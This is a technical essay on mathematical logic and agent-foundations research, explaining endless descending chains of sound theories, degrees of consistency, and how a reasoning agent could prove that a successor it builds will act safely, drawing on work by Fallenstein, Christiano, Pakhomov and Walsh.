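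Fallenstein and Soares also use discounting to reduce the trust that an agent needs. Their agent compares the total discounted utility of an action with that of the default, where the utility at each step lies between 0 and 1. These totals are infinite sums, but the agent can state the comparison in terms of finite ones:

For all s and t, the action's total up to step s, plus the most that all later steps could add, is at least the default's total up to step t.

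As s grows, the maximum that later steps could add shrinks to zero, so this statement is equivalent to the original comparison. If the utilities and discounts are computable fractions with a computable sum, a program can check the statement for any particular s and t. The statement is therefore a Π1 sentence, and trust in such sentences can pass along an endless chain of true theories.

Discounting fails if the stakes grow faster than the discount shrinks them. If the payoff for pressing triples at each step while the discount halves it, each step of delay makes pressing worth 1.5 times as much. Fallenstein and Soares avoid this by capping the utility at each step. Taylor asks the harder question of whether people would want such a goal. It would imply that a wonderful civilisation that lasted long enough and then died out would be almost as good as one that lasted forever.

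An agent could also press because it doubts its successors. If it believes there is always some chance they will fail, pressing now is better than relying on them to press later. In Taylor's version, the agent would press if the probability of a later press were anything below 1. But her rules force that probability to be exactly 1, so the doubt would have to come from something the rules leave out, such as hardware that might break.

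None of these changes to the agent makes the theories in the chain true, because the formula Press(n) is about what Tₙ proves, regardless of what a real agent does. If the designers give their agents a discounted goal but keep a computable, endless chain with full trust, the first agent may well press the button, but its theory will still prove the false sentence Later(0). To have true theories in such a chain, the designers must also accept less than full trust, which the discounted goal allows.

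## An infinite chain of true theories that passes on only consistency

In an endless chain of true theories, each theory must prove something weaker than the full soundness of the next. Consistency is an obvious candidate. Fallenstein's *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent* describes such a chain, which Paul Christiano and Fallenstein built in December 2013. The note is one of seven short reports MIRI released after a workshop that month, along with Yudkowsky's note on the button.

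### The construction

The chain is Herreshoff's with one change. Let ψ(n) be the formula "n does not encode a proof of a contradiction in ZFC". The theory Tₙ has the axioms of PA and one more:

"if ψ(n), then Tₙ₊₁ is consistent".

A single sentence replaces the soundness schema. If ZFC is consistent, T₀ can prove ψ(0), which removes the guard as before and leaves Con(T₁). T₁ proves Con(T₂) in the same way, and so on without end.

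The guard never fails, so any one theory could drop it and keep the same theorems, since Tₙ is equivalent to PA + Con(Tₙ₊₁). But dropping it from every theory at once produces a different chain, in which Sₙ is PA + Con(Sₙ₊₁), and all of those theories are contradictory. The two chains differ because Con(Tₙ₊₁) is a sentence about the program that lists the axioms of Tₙ₊₁, and that program prints the guard. *Nonlinearity and illfoundedness in the hierarchy of large cardinal consistency strength* (Hamkins, 2022) explains the general point, which goes back to Feferman, that two descriptions of the same theory can have consistency statements of very different strength.

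Logicians often dismiss such chains as artificial. Łełyk and Walsh doubt that anyone can define one using only natural theories. Hamkins disagrees and argues that some "cautious" ways of listing the axioms of set theory are natural. These listings stop if a contradiction turns up, so they resemble the guard. The dispute matters for explaining why familiar mathematical theories are so neatly ordered by strength, but it matters less to someone designing an agent, who needs axioms that are true and that a program can list.

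### Why the theories are true

To prove that the theories are consistent, Fallenstein varies the proof for Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's chain. The argument starts inside ZFC:

1. Suppose that ZFC is inconsistent, and let N be the smallest number that encodes a contradiction.
2. The guard of T_N fails, so PA already proves the extra axiom of T_N. T_N therefore has the same theorems as PA.
3. T_N₋₁ then has the same theorems as PA + Con(PA), the theory before it has the same theorems as PA + Con(PA + Con(PA)), and so on up to T₀.
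4. ZFC proves that the axioms of PA are true, and so that each of these consistency statements is true as well.
5. So T₀ is consistent.

ZFC thus proves "if ZFC is inconsistent, then T₀ is consistent". As with Herreshoff's chain, it follows that if ZFC is consistent, so is T₀, because otherwise ZFC would prove its own consistency. Every later theory is then consistent too.

Because Tₙ₊₁ is consistent, the sentence "if ψ(n), then Tₙ₊₁ is consistent" is true. It is the only axiom of Tₙ that does not belong to PA, so all the axioms of Tₙ are true. Tₙ is therefore sound, meaning that it proves only true sentences.

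This step fails for Herreshoff's chain, where the extra axioms of T₀ are true only if T₁ is sound, which requires T₂ to be sound, and so on forever. In the present chain, these axioms are true if T₁ is merely consistent, and the proof above shows that T₁ is consistent without assuming that any theory in the chain is sound.

The change also blocks the argument by which every theory in Herreshoff's chain proves that ZF is inconsistent. That argument requires T₀ to prove "if T₁ proves that ZF is inconsistent, then ZF is inconsistent". The inconsistency of ZF is a Σ1 sentence, and a consistent theory can prove false Σ1 sentences, so Con(T₁) does not justify this inference.

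Fallenstein adds a version for readers who would rather not rely on ZFC. Its guard is "n does not encode a proof of a contradiction in T₀", which the diagonal lemma allows even though T₀ is part of the chain. If T₀ were inconsistent, some guard would fail, and T₀ would have the same theorems as PA with finitely many rounds of consistency statements added, so that theory would be inconsistent too. Anyone who believes that the axioms of PA are true already believes that all such theories are consistent, and can therefore conclude that T₀ is consistent.

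### From consistency to trust in Π1 sentences

A consistent theory never proves a false Π1 sentence. The agent at T₀ can use this fact only if it can prove it about T₁. Suppose T₁ proves that the dam holds every day, but the dam breaks on some day d. PA proves that the dam breaks on day d, so T₁ does too, which makes T₁ inconsistent. Since T₀ proves Con(T₁), it also proves that if T₁ proves the dam always holds, then the dam always holds.

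T₀ doesn't prove which day d is, so the argument uses the general fact that whenever a calculation has a certain result, PA proves that it has that result. PA can prove this fact about itself, so the whole argument can be carried out in T₀.

The argument about dams works for every Π1 formula φ, so T₀ proves "for every x, if T₁ proves φ(x), then φ(x)", which is the soundness schema restricted to Π1 formulas. Conversely, any theory that proves this schema can prove Con(T₁), because 0 = 1 is a false Π1 sentence. Pakhomov and Walsh note that a theory much weaker than PA proves that the schema and Con(T₁) are equivalent. Proving a successor's theory consistent is therefore equivalent to trusting that theory about Π1 sentences.

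### Goals that the chain can serve

Fallenstein's example of a suitable goal is "do not destroy the world". If a program can calculate from the agent's model what has happened by any time t, it can check whether the world still exists at t. The goal requires the world to exist at every t, so the statement that the goal is met is a Π1 sentence.

The difficult step in the parent's argument was "for every action b, if the successor's axioms prove that b is safe, then b is safe". "b is safe" means that if the successor performs b, either the world survives at every time or the default stays in place. Suppose a program can also check day by day whether the default is in place. Then if "b is safe" were false, a finite record could refute it by showing that the successor performed b, the world ended by a certain time, and the default was gone by a certain day. "b is safe" is therefore a Π1 sentence,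 and T₀ trusts T₁ about it.

The agent at T₀ may therefore build a successor at T₁. By the same argument, that successor may build one at T₂, and the chain of successors can continue indefinitely.

How the action is described also matters. "Open the valve at noon" causes no difficulty, but "run the pump forever" does. The sentence "if the pump runs forever, the dam always holds" is false only if the pump never stops and the dam still breaks, and no finite record can show that a pump never stops. A consistent theory could therefore prove this sentence even when it is false, by falsely proving that the pump will eventually stop. Fallenstein avoids the problem by requiring that a bounded calculation can settle whether the agent has performed the action.

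### A goal with no deadline

The licensing argument fails for the goal "on some day, someone presses the button". Suppose T₁ proves that someone will press the button if its agent performs b, but the agent performs b and nobody ever presses it. For each day, PA can prove that nobody pressed the button on that day, but none of these theorems contradicts the claim that somebody will press it later. No single day yields a contradiction in T₁, so Con(T₁) gives the parent no reason to believe that someone will press the button.

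T₁ is sound, so an agent that reasons in it would be right about the button. But the agent at T₀ cannot prove this and must leave the default in place.

A cleverer argument in T₀ would not help in general. Suppose a machine runs any program a customer types in and returns the customer's deposit when the program halts. "The customer will get the deposit back" can then express any Σ1 sentence. To justify letting a successor decide which programs to accept, T₀ would have to prove that T₁ proves no false Σ1 sentence. Łełyk and Walsh explain that this condition is equivalent to T₁ being consistent with every true Π1 sentence.

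Suppose T₀ could prove that. Since T₁ includes PA, T₀ would also prove that PA is consistent with every true Π1 sentence. T₀ proves Con(T₁), which is a Π1 sentence, so it would prove that PA + Con(T₁) is consistent. But T₀ can also prove that this theory has the same theorems as T₀, so it would prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second theorem forbids.

Łełyk and Walsh cite a more general result that adding true Σ2 sentences to a theory never lets it prove the original theory's 1-consistency, unless the extended theory is inconsistent. True Π1 sentences, including every consistency statement in this chain, are a special case. A chain that passes on trust in Σ1 sentences therefore needs axioms of a more complex form.

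The chain can still pass on trust in claims about a press with a deadline, and in Fallenstein and Soares's discounted comparison of outcomes, which is a Π1 sentence.

The agents in Yudkowsky's story fare better with these theories than with full trust. Each agent still leaves the button alone only if its theory proves that a later agent will press it. Suppose that nobody after agent 7 ever presses it. Then "some agent after agent 8 presses" is false, so the sound theory T₈ does not prove it, and agent 8 presses the button, which contradicts the assumption. The same argument works for any number in place of 7, so after every agent there is a later one that presses the button.

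### What each generation loses

Every agent's theory proves everything that its successor's theory proves. The extra axiom of T₁ is "if ψ(1), then T₂ is consistent", which is a Π1 sentence. T₀ proves that T₁ proves this axiom, and that every Π1 sentence T₁ proves is true, so T₀ proves the axiom too. The theories still get strictly weaker, because T₀ proves Con(T₁) and T₁ cannot.

| Sentence | T₀ proves it | T₁ proves it | T₂ proves it |
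|---|---|---|---|
| T₀ is consistent | No | No | No |
| T₁ is consistent | Yes | No | No |
| T₂ is consistent | Yes | Yes | No |
| T₃ is consistent | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| PA + Con(PA) is consistent | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Every Goodstein sequence ends | No | No | No |

The loss can affect the goals the chain was built for. Suppose a machine searches for a contradiction in T₁ and opens a floodgate if it finds one. The agent at T₀ can prove that the gate will stay shut, so it may switch the machine on, but its successor at T₁ can never approve the same machine.

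Although T₀ proves everything that the later theories prove, the agents change theories because an agent at T₀ can license a successor at T₁ but not one at T₀. T₀ is not the best theory available to the designers either, since T₀ + Con(T₀) is also true and proves more. Any true theory that a program can list has a stronger true theory above it, so designers can never choose the best one.

Every generation does keep a fixed set of theorems. Each Tₙ proves that the next theory is consistent, and that theory includes PA, so each Tₙ proves Con(PA). Since the next theory also proves Con(PA), each Tₙ proves that PA + Con(PA) is consistent. The same argument can be repeated any finite number of times.

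None of these theories can prove Goodstein's theorem, although every agent in Herreshoff's chain could. Each Tₙ amounts to PA with one true Π1 sentence added. If such a theory proved that every Goodstein sequence ends, PA would prove that a search for either the end of the sequence or a counterexample to the added sentence always succeeds. There is no counterexample, so the search must run to the end of the sequence. But the lengths of Goodstein sequences grow faster than the running time of any search that PA can prove always succeeds. Designers who want their agents to have this theorem can use PA+1 as the base theory instead of PA, and every generation will then keep it.

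Fallenstein also considered the theories' proof-theoretic ordinals. A stronger theory never has a smaller ordinal, so along the chain the ordinals can only fall or stay the same. They cannot fall forever, so from some generation onward they are all equal. Fallenstein conjectured that every theory in the chain has the ordinal ε₀, like PA, but did not check this.

A theorem commonly credited to Kreisel settles the conjecture. Walsh (2022), in *Characterizations of ordinal analysis*, states it for extensions of ACA₀, a theory that adds variables for sets of numbers to PA but proves no new sentences about numbers alone. If a theory meets a soundness condition, as ACA₀ does, then its ordinal does not change when we add a true sentence of the form "there is a set of numbers such that …", where the rest of the sentence quantifies only over numbers. Sentences that do not mention sets count as having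 this form, so the theorem covers the extra axiom of every Tₙ. ACA₀ has the ordinal ε₀ (*A robust proof-theoretic well-ordering*, 2022), so adding any of these axioms to it leaves its ordinal at ε₀.

We can infer less about the agents from this result than it seems. By the same theorem, adding Con(ZFC) to PA would leave the ordinal at ε₀, even though PA + Con(ZFC) proves far more Π1 sentences than PA. The ordinals in the finite chain from PA+3 fell only because the soundness schema there covered formulas containing the symbol X, which stands for an arbitrary set. Walsh points out that theories of different consistency strength can share an ordinal, and that the ordinals designed to measure consistency strength depend on the choice of notation. Even a finer ordinal measure could not fall at every step of this chain because, as Fallenstein argues, ordinals cannot fall forever.

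### No proof of every link at once

PA can prove that T₀ proves Con(T₁), that T₁ proves Con(T₂), and so on for any particular link. But it cannot prove the single statement

"for every n, Tₙ proves Con(Tₙ₊₁)".

Call this statement L. Fallenstein mentions that an argument based on Löb's theorem rules out a proof of L in PA. One such argument uses the sentence A, "every theory in the chain is inconsistent". Suppose that PA proves L. Then PA can also reason as follows:

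1. Suppose that PA proves A.
2. Every Tₙ includes PA, so every Tₙ proves A, and in particular proves that Tₙ₊₁ is inconsistent.
3. By L, every Tₙ also proves that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent.
4. So every Tₙ is inconsistent, which is what A states.

PA therefore proves "if PA proves A, then A", and by Löb's theorem it proves A. T₀ then proves that T₁ is inconsistent. Since T₀ also proves Con(T₁), T₀ is inconsistent. But T₀ is consistent if ZFC is, so PA does not prove L.

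The argument does not use the guard, so it gives another proof of the general theorem, which Pakhomov and Walsh prove by removing the first theory from the sequence.

Long before 2013, Haim Gaifman asked whether there is a computable sequence of consistent theories in which each proves the consistency of the next, and Friedman, Smoryński and Solovay independently found the answer. Such sequences exist, even with sound theories, but PA cannot prove L for any of them. Łełyk and Walsh trace this answer to books by Smoryński (1985) and Lindström (1997). Christiano and Fallenstein's contribution was to connect a chain of this kind with the licensing of agents.

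The designers can prove L if they assume that ZFC is consistent, because PA + Con(ZFC) proves that every guard holds. They cannot share this assumption with the agents by adding Con(ZFC) to every theory in the definition. PA would then prove that every theory can remove its own guard, which would make L provable and the chain contradictory.

The agents cannot prove L themselves either. T₀ proves that if L holds, so does every guard. If a guard failed, the theory at that point would be equivalent to PA, and T₀ proves that PA is consistent and that PA therefore cannot prove the consistency of a theory that includes PA. So if T₀ proved L, it would also prove Con(ZFC). But ZFC together with the false axiom "ZFC is inconsistent" proves every axiom of T₀, because under that axiom the chain is finite and all its theories up to the first failed guard are true. If T₀ proved Con(ZFC), the combined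 theory would be inconsistent, and ZFC would prove its own consistency.

T₀ cannot prove that L is false, because L is true and T₀ is sound. An agent at T₀ can therefore prove that each of the first million generations will be able to license the next, but it can't prove whether this continues forever. Unlike its counterpart in Herreshoff's chain, it would not approve a plan that depends on the line of successors ending.

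## How much trust an endless chain of true theories can pass on

Christiano and Fallenstein's chain passes on trust in Π1 sentences. Full trust is too strong, because the button argument shows that every theory in a computable chain with full trust proves something false. Pakhomov and Walsh showed in 2018 that an endless computable chain of true theories can also pass on trust in Σ1 and Π2 sentences, but not in Σ2 sentences.

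### Degrees of consistency

A theory T is *n-consistent* if T together with any one true Πₙ sentence is consistent. For n = 0 this is ordinary consistency, since PA already proves every true sentence that a finite calculation can check.

Suppose T proves that a letter will arrive, but it never does. "The letter never arrives" is then a true Π1 sentence, and adding it to T produces a contradiction. T is therefore not 1-consistent, although it may well be consistent. The same reasoning works for larger n, and Łełyk and Walsh record that three conditions on a theory are equivalent:

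- T is n-consistent.
- T proves no false Σₙ sentence.
- T proves no false Πₙ₊₁ sentence.

The first two are equivalent because the negation of a false Σₙ sentence is a true Πₙ sentence. For the third, suppose T proves a false Πₙ₊₁ sentence of the form "for every x, …". Then the sentence fails for some number, and T proves the instance for that number, which is a false Σₙ sentence.

An n-consistent theory T is also consistent with every true Σₙ₊₁ sentence. Such a sentence states that some number meets a Πₙ condition, and since it is true, there is a specific number that does. T is consistent with the statement that this number meets the condition, and that statement implies the Σₙ₊₁ sentence.

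Unlike full trust, "T is n-consistent" can be expressed as a single arithmetical sentence, because for each fixed n a formula defines the set of true Πₙ sentences. This sentence is Πₙ₊₁.

| What the parent proves about the successor's theory | Sentences the parent can then trust it about | A goal of that kind | Can an endless computable chain of such theories pass this on? |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is consistent | Π1 | The dam holds every day. | Yes |
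| It is 1-consistent | Σ1 and Π2 | After every time there is a later time at which a nurse checks the patient. | Yes |
| It is 2-consistent | Σ2 and Π3 | There is a day after which the fever never returns. | No |

### Why the old guard fails for 1-consistency

Changing one word in Christiano and Fallenstein's axiom, the obvious way to build a chain for 1-consistency, makes the theories false for much the same reason as in Herreshoff's chain. The axiom would then read "if n does not encode a proof of a contradiction in ZFC, then Tₙ₊₁ is 1-consistent".

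Let Uₙ again be Tₙ + Con(ZFC). Con(ZFC) implies that every guard holds, so Uₙ proves that Tₙ₊₁ is 1-consistent and therefore consistent with every true Π1 sentence. Con(ZFC) is a Π1 sentence and an axiom of Uₙ, so Uₙ proves Con(Uₙ₊₁). As in Herreshoff's chain, T₀ therefore proves that ZFC is inconsistent. If ZFC is consistent, that is a false Σ1 sentence, so T₀ is not 1-consistent.

These guards fail because "every guard holds" is a Π1 sentence, and trust in the next theory's 1-consistency extends to that theory with such a sentence added. A working guard has to make "every guard holds" more complex than Π1.

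### A guard about witnesses

Łełyk and Walsh give a general construction that supplies such a guard. With PA as the base, it uses a stronger theory S, which is PA plus the statement that, for every k, k rounds of adding 1-consistency to PA give a 1-consistent theory. The first round adds the sentence "PA is 1-consistent", the next adds the 1-consistency of the resulting theory, and so on. The axioms of PA are true, so all these sentences are true, and S is sound.

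The program that lists the axioms of Tₙ works like this:

1. It prints the axioms of PA.
2. It goes through the numbers up to n and picks out those that encode proofs in S of Σ1 sentences.
3. For each of these sentences it searches for a witness, a number that makes the sentence true.
4. If it finds all the witnesses, it prints one more axiom, "Tₙ₊₁ is 1-consistent".

The guard requires every Σ1 sentence with an early proof in S to have a witness. Since S is sound, every search for a witness succeeds, and every theory gets its extra axiom. But the claim that the search succeeds for every n is a Π2 sentence, which states that S is 1-consistent. Even if a theory proves that its successor is 1-consistent, this does not imply that the successor is consistent with a true Π2 sentence, so the argument against the old guard does not work against this one.

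It remains to show that T₀ is 1-consistent. The proof begins inside S:

1. Suppose that S is not 1-consistent, and let N be the smallest number that encodes a proof in S of a false Σ1 sentence A.
2. The search for a witness to A never ends, so T_N has only the axioms of PA.
3. All the searches for smaller numbers succeed. T_N₋₁ is therefore PA plus the sentence "T_N is 1-consistent", and so on up to T₀, which amounts to PA with N rounds of 1-consistency added.
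4. By the extra axiom of S, this theory is 1-consistent.

Step 3 needs an extra assumption, because PA cannot prove that the search for a witness to A will fail. Łełyk and Walsh therefore add the sentence "A has no witness", which is true and Π1. Adding a true Π1 sentence to a 1-consistent theory keeps the theory 1-consistent.

S thus proves "if T₀ is not 1-consistent, then S is 1-consistent". Suppose that T₀ is not 1-consistent, so that it contradicts some true Π1 sentence P. The contradiction has a finite proof, which S can check, so S + P proves that T₀ is not 1-consistent and hence that S is 1-consistent. But S + P is consistent, because all its axioms are true, and a consistent theory formed by adding a true Π1 sentence to S cannot prove that S is 1-consistent. So T₀ must be 1-consistent.

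T₀ proves that T₁ is 1-consistent. This is a Π2 sentence, and a 1-consistent theory proves no false Π2 sentence, so T₁ is 1-consistent too. The same argument applies to each later theory in turn. All the extra axioms are therefore true, and every theory in the chain is sound.

Pakhomov and Walsh's own earlier example uses false theories. Its base is elementary arithmetic, a theory much weaker than PA. The nth theory adds the statement that there is a number p such that p encodes a proof, in a certain fragment of PA, of a false Σ1 sentence, and p − n rounds of 1-consistency over the base give a 1-consistent theory. Each theory has one more round than the next, so it can prove the next one 1-consistent. The fragment is sound, so no such p exists. In a model of these theories, p is nonstandard, so subtracting 1 at every generation never brings it down to 0, as in Visser's chain. The theories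 are nevertheless 1-consistent, so every Σ1 or Π2 sentence they prove is true. The false statement they share is the Σ2 sentence that the fragment proves a Σ1 sentence with no witness.

### Checking the patient again and again

Suppose an agent's goal is that, no matter how much time has passed, a nurse will check the patient at some later point. Consistency alone gives a parent no reason to trust its successor about this goal, just as it gave none when the goal was to press a button eventually, with no deadline.

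In the chain for 1-consistency, the agent at T₀ can license a successor at T₁. As before, suppose that a bounded calculation can settle whether the successor has performed an action b, and whether the default is in place at any given time. Then "b is safe" means that if the successor performs b, the following holds:

"for all times s and t, either a nurse checks the patient at some time after s, or the default is in place at t".

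This is false for some choice of s and t exactly when the checks stop for good and the default also fails at some time. It has the form "for all …, for some …", so "b is safe" is a Π2 sentence, and T₀ proves that T₁ is right about every Π2 sentence that T₁ proves. The agent at T₁ can license one at T₂ for the same reason.

The goal of having a letter delivered also fits, because a condition of the form "the letter arrives on some day, or the default is always in place" is Π2. Running a pump forever, which caused trouble in the chain for consistency, fits too. "If the pump runs forever, the dam always holds" means that for every day, either the dam holds on that day or the pump stops at some time. This is a Π2 sentence, so a 1-consistent theory cannot prove it if it is false.

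A parent can now also let its successor run the machine that accepts a customer's program and returns the deposit when the program halts. This is because "this program halts" is a Σ1 sentence, and T₀ proves that every Σ1 sentence T₁ proves is true.

The agents can also prove Goodstein's theorem, which none of Christiano and Fallenstein's theories could prove with PA as the base. Each theory proves that the next one is 1-consistent, and since the next one includes PA, it follows that PA proves no false Σ1 sentence. The proof in PA+1 needed no more trust in PA than this, so an agent in any generation can open the deposit machine that depends on the theorem.

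This kind of trust still does not extend to claims of a permanent cure. "There is a day after which the fever never returns" is a Σ2 sentence, and a 1-consistent theory may prove it of a patient whose fever keeps coming back. Designers can avoid the problem by naming the day, if someone can commit to one in advance. "The fever never returns after day 30" is a Π1 sentence, and even the weaker chain can pass on trust in it.

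### Why no computable chain passes on 2-consistency

For a goal like the permanent cure, a parent would need to prove that its successor's theory is 2-consistent. Pakhomov and Walsh prove that if each theory in a computable chain proves that the next one is 2-consistent, then the first theory is not 2-consistent. Since the chain could start at any of its theories, none of them is 2-consistent.

Their proof uses Gödel's second theorem. With PA as the base, let D be the sentence that some program lists an endless sequence of theories with two properties: the first theory is 2-consistent, and every theory includes PA and proves the next one 2-consistent. The following argument takes place in PA + D:

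1. Take such a sequence, T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on, and remove T₀.
2. Let F be the sentence "every theory in the shortened sequence includes PA and proves the next one 2-consistent". F is true by D.
3. F is a Π2 sentence, because it states that for every theory in the sequence, and every axiom of PA, certain proofs exist.
4. T₀ is 2-consistent, so it is consistent with every true Π2 sentence. Hence T₀ + F is consistent.
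5. T₀ proves that T₁, the first theory of the shortened sequence, is 2-consistent. Together with F this implies D.
6. So T₀ + F proves D. Since it also includes PA and is consistent, PA + D is consistent.

PA + D has therefore proved its own consistency. By Gödel's second theorem it is inconsistent, so PA refutes D.

Step 4 determines where the limit falls. A 1-consistent theory is consistent with every true Π1 and Σ2 sentence, but F is Π2, so the step fails for a chain that passes on only 1-consistency. Consistency alone guarantees even less, so the step also fails for a chain that passes on only consistency. The Friedman–Smoryński–Solovay theorem gets around this by assuming that PA proves F, but a guard can make that assumption fail. The proof for 2-consistency needs F only to be true, so no guard can block it.

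### The same limit from the button

The button argument gives the same result. Herreshoff, Fallenstein and Armstrong assumed full trust, but their proof used it only for Later(n), the sentence that some agent after n presses the button. Agent n presses exactly when Tₙ does not prove Later(n). "Tₙ proves Later(n)" is Σ1 because it states that a proof exists, so its negation, Press(n), is Π1. Later(n) puts "for some m > n" in front of the Π1 formula Press(m), so it is a Σ2 sentence.

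The same argument applies to a computable chain in which every theory includes PA and proves the next one 2-consistent. The proof needs trust only at the step where Tₙ infers Later(n+1) from the premise that Tₙ₊₁ proves it. Tₙ can make this inference because it proves that Tₙ₊₁ is 2-consistent, and a 2-consistent theory proves no false Σ2 sentence. The rest of the proof is unchanged, so every Tₙ proves Later(n) and nobody presses.

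Every Tₙ therefore proves a false Σ2 sentence, so none of the theories is 2-consistent, which is the conclusion Pakhomov and Walsh reach. The proof of the 2013 theorem thus already gave this limit, but the theorem was stated with a stronger assumption than the proof needed.

The button argument identifies a false sentence in each theory, whereas the proof from Gödel's theorem shows only that the theories are not 2-consistent. Neither proof can be extended to 1-consistency, because the chain with the guard about witnesses exists. In that chain, the button argument fails at the one step that uses trust, because the parent would need to trust its successor about a Σ2 sentence but can trust it only about Σ1 and Π2 sentences.

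### Chains that no program can list

Both proofs assume that one program lists the whole chain. Antonio Montalbán and Volodymyr Shavrukov each asked whether a chain for 2-consistency could exist without this assumption. Each theory would still have a program that lists its axioms, but no single program would list the axioms of the nth theory for every n.

The guard about witnesses suggests how to build such a chain. For 2-consistency, the guard would require every Σ2 sentence with an early proof in a suitable stronger theory to be true. No program can check this in general, but an arithmetical formula can express it and so can define the chain.

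Łełyk and Walsh show that the answer then depends on how the formula describes the chain. It can pick out the axioms of the nth theory directly, or it can pick out the number of a program that lists them. In the second case there is a further choice. Each theory may trust the next one under its description, as "whatever program the formula picks out for n + 1", or it may trust one particular program. For 2-consistent theories that include PA, the results are:

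| The formula picks out | Each theory proves 2-consistent | A chain exists for some | No chain exists for any |
|---|---|---|---|
| the axioms of the nth theory | the theory with the axioms that the formula picks out for n + 1 | Π1 formula | Σ1 formula |
| a program for the nth theory | the theory of whatever program the formula picks out for n + 1 | Π2 formula | Σ2 formula |
| a program for the nth theory | the theory of the particular program that comes next | no result given | Σ2 formula, if each theory proves that the formula picks out some program for n + 1 |

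Łełyk and Walsh state the theorem behind the last row only for Σ1 formulas, but their summary and proof cover Σ2 formulas.

The "no" in the first row is Pakhomov and Walsh's theorem, because a Σ1 formula for the axioms amounts to a program that lists them. The "yes" beside it concerns a formula that is only slightly more complex. The natural way to write the guard gives a Σ2 formula, of the form "there are witnesses such that …". To reduce this to Π1, Łełyk and Walsh replace the extra axiom with a long conjunction that repeats it many times. If the conjunction is long enough, all the witnesses are smaller than its code, so the search for them is bounded and only a Π1 condition is left.

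If a Σ2 formula assigns exactly one program to every n, a machine can find each program by revising its guesses. It revises its guess only finitely often for each n, but there is no general way to tell which revision is the last. The second row therefore rules out a chain whose programs can be found this way. The same kind of machine can decide which sentences are axioms in the first row's Π1 chain. So the answer to Montalbán and Shavrukov's question is yes for lists of axioms, but no for lists of programs under the conditions in the table.

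The description of the next theory matters because PA can confirm each guard in the chain for 1-consistency but has no general way to confirm guards about Σ2 sentences. In the new chains, a theory can prove "the next theory, whatever it is, is 2-consistent" without being able to prove that a particular program lists that theory. A parent that reads its successor's code is examining a particular program, so the last row of the table applies to it most directly.

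This had already come up in the 2013 discussion. After MIRI published the button theorem with *Results from MIRI's December workshop*, a reader pointed out that its proof tacitly assumed that a formula of arithmetic defines the sequence of theories. The reader added that an AI would need a computable sequence anyway, and someone conceded in a reply that the proof did make this assumption.

The objection is correct, and counting the quantifiers in the button argument shows how far it reaches. Suppose a Σ5 formula picks out the axioms of each theory. Then "Tₙ proves" is also Σ5, Press(n) is Π5, and Later(n) is Σ6. Full trust covers sentences of every class, so the argument still works as long as each theory trusts the next one as the formula describes it. Under that condition, no arithmetical formula, however complex, can define an endless chain of true theories with full trust. By contrast,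 a chain for 2-consistency needs to go only one step beyond what a program can list.

### Trust that always runs out

For a stronger kind of trust, no endless chain exists, not even an undefinable one. This trust concerns sentences that quantify over sets of numbers as well as numbers. A Π¹₁ sentence has the form "for every set X of numbers, …", where the rest quantifies only over numbers. A set can encode an endless record of events, so one example is "whatever requests arrive, day after day without end, the office answers each of them". A Σ¹₁ sentence begins with "there is a set X of numbers" instead.

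A theory is *Π¹₁-sound* if every Π¹₁ sentence it proves is true. ACA₀ is the extension of PA with variables for sets. Pakhomov and Walsh prove that there is no endless sequence of Π¹₁-sound theories that include ACA₀ in which each theory proves the next one Π¹₁-sound.

The proof again removes the first theory, T₀, from a supposed sequence. In the argument for 2-consistency, F described the rest of the sequence using a program. Here F can simply state that some set encodes a suitable sequence beginning with T₁. This is a Σ¹₁ sentence, and a Π¹₁-sound theory is consistent with every true Σ¹₁ sentence. The argument therefore applies to every sequence, even one that no program or formula can define, and the 2013 objection has no counterpart here.

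Since no chain of these theories descends forever, each theory has a rank, the smallest ordinal greater than the ranks of all the Π¹₁-sound theories that it proves Π¹₁-sound. ACA₀ has rank 0, and α rounds of adding Π¹₁-soundness to ACA₀ give a theory of rank α whose proof-theoretic ordinal is ε_α. The rank equals the proof-theoretic ordinal for any theory of this kind that is strong enough to prove that every set of numbers belongs to some model of ACA₀ whose numbers are the standard ones. Pakhomov and Walsh emphasise that the ranks do not depend on a choice of notation for ordinals, a dependence that had troubled earlier attempts to measure theories by counting rounds.

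If agents need this kind of trust in one another, and that trust is warranted, the rank falls with every generation, so the line must end, just as it must for agents that start at PA+3. *Generalized Ordinal Analysis and Reflection Principles in Set Theory* (Jeon and Walsh, 2023) extends the approach to set theory, where suitable soundness principles again give an ordering of theories with no infinite descending chains.

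### Why natural theories do not seem to descend

The ranking also bears on an old puzzle about the theories that mathematicians actually use. These range from weak fragments of arithmetic to strong extensions of set theory, and some contradict each other. Yet the ones that logicians have managed to compare by consistency strength form a single line with no endless descents. Walsh quotes Sy Friedman, Michael Rathjen and Andreas Weiermann, who report that people have called this "one of the great mysteries of the foundations of mathematics". All the known endless descents use self-reference or similar devices, as the guarded chains do.

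Nobody can yet prove that natural theories never form an endless descending chain, because nobody has defined "natural". Walsh allows that the pattern might be an illusion caused by a shortage of examples. But the theorem about Π¹₁-soundness offers part of an explanation. When logicians show that one natural theory proves another consistent, their proof often shows that the first also proves the second Π¹₁-sound. If every theory in a chain proved the next one Π¹₁-sound, and all were Π¹₁-sound extensions of ACA₀, the chain would have to end.

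The theorem about 2-consistency also supports this view. It allows descents of 2-consistent theories, but only ones too complex for a program to list, and a series of theories anyone would call natural seems unlikely to be that complex. Neither theorem excludes a natural descent in which each theory proves only the consistency or the 1-consistency of the next. Computable chains of both kinds exist, so to explain them, one would have to say what is unnatural about a guard.

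## Whether an agent could use such a chain

In the 2013 discussion of the button theorem, the reader who had found the unstated assumption in its proof also doubted that a chain of theories could ever be useful, because a computable chain always collapses into a single theory. Fallenstein agreed about the collapse, at least for chains with full trust whose theories include PA. If T₁ proves a sentence, then PA proves that T₁ proves it, and so does T₀, which includes PA. By the soundness schema, T₀ then proves the sentence itself. The same argument works at every later link, so T₀ contains all the later theories.

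Fallenstein argued that an agent shouldn't reject T₁ just because T₀ is stronger, since every sound theory that includes PA has a stronger one above it. Fallenstein added that an agent that uses T₀ can license a successor that uses T₁, but not one that uses T₀.

This reply is right. The reader considered only which theorems each theory proves, and T₁ is redundant in that respect, but an agent at T₀ that needs a successor must either choose one at T₁ or further down the chain, or have none. However, the reply doesn't show that anyone needs infinitely many such theories, since a long finite chain also gives each agent a successor that it can license.

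### Ten thousand replacements

Suppose a system will replace its trusted checker, the part that accepts or rejects proofs, at most 10,000 times. If the designers start it at T+10,000, it will never run out of theories. Adopting a new search method does not use up a step as long as the old checker still checks the proofs that the method finds. An agent at T+10,000 can also build a thousand successors at T+9,999 using only one step. At one replacement a day, the theories last 27 years. At one a second, they last less than three hours, but the designers could start at T+10¹² and have enough for 30,000 years.

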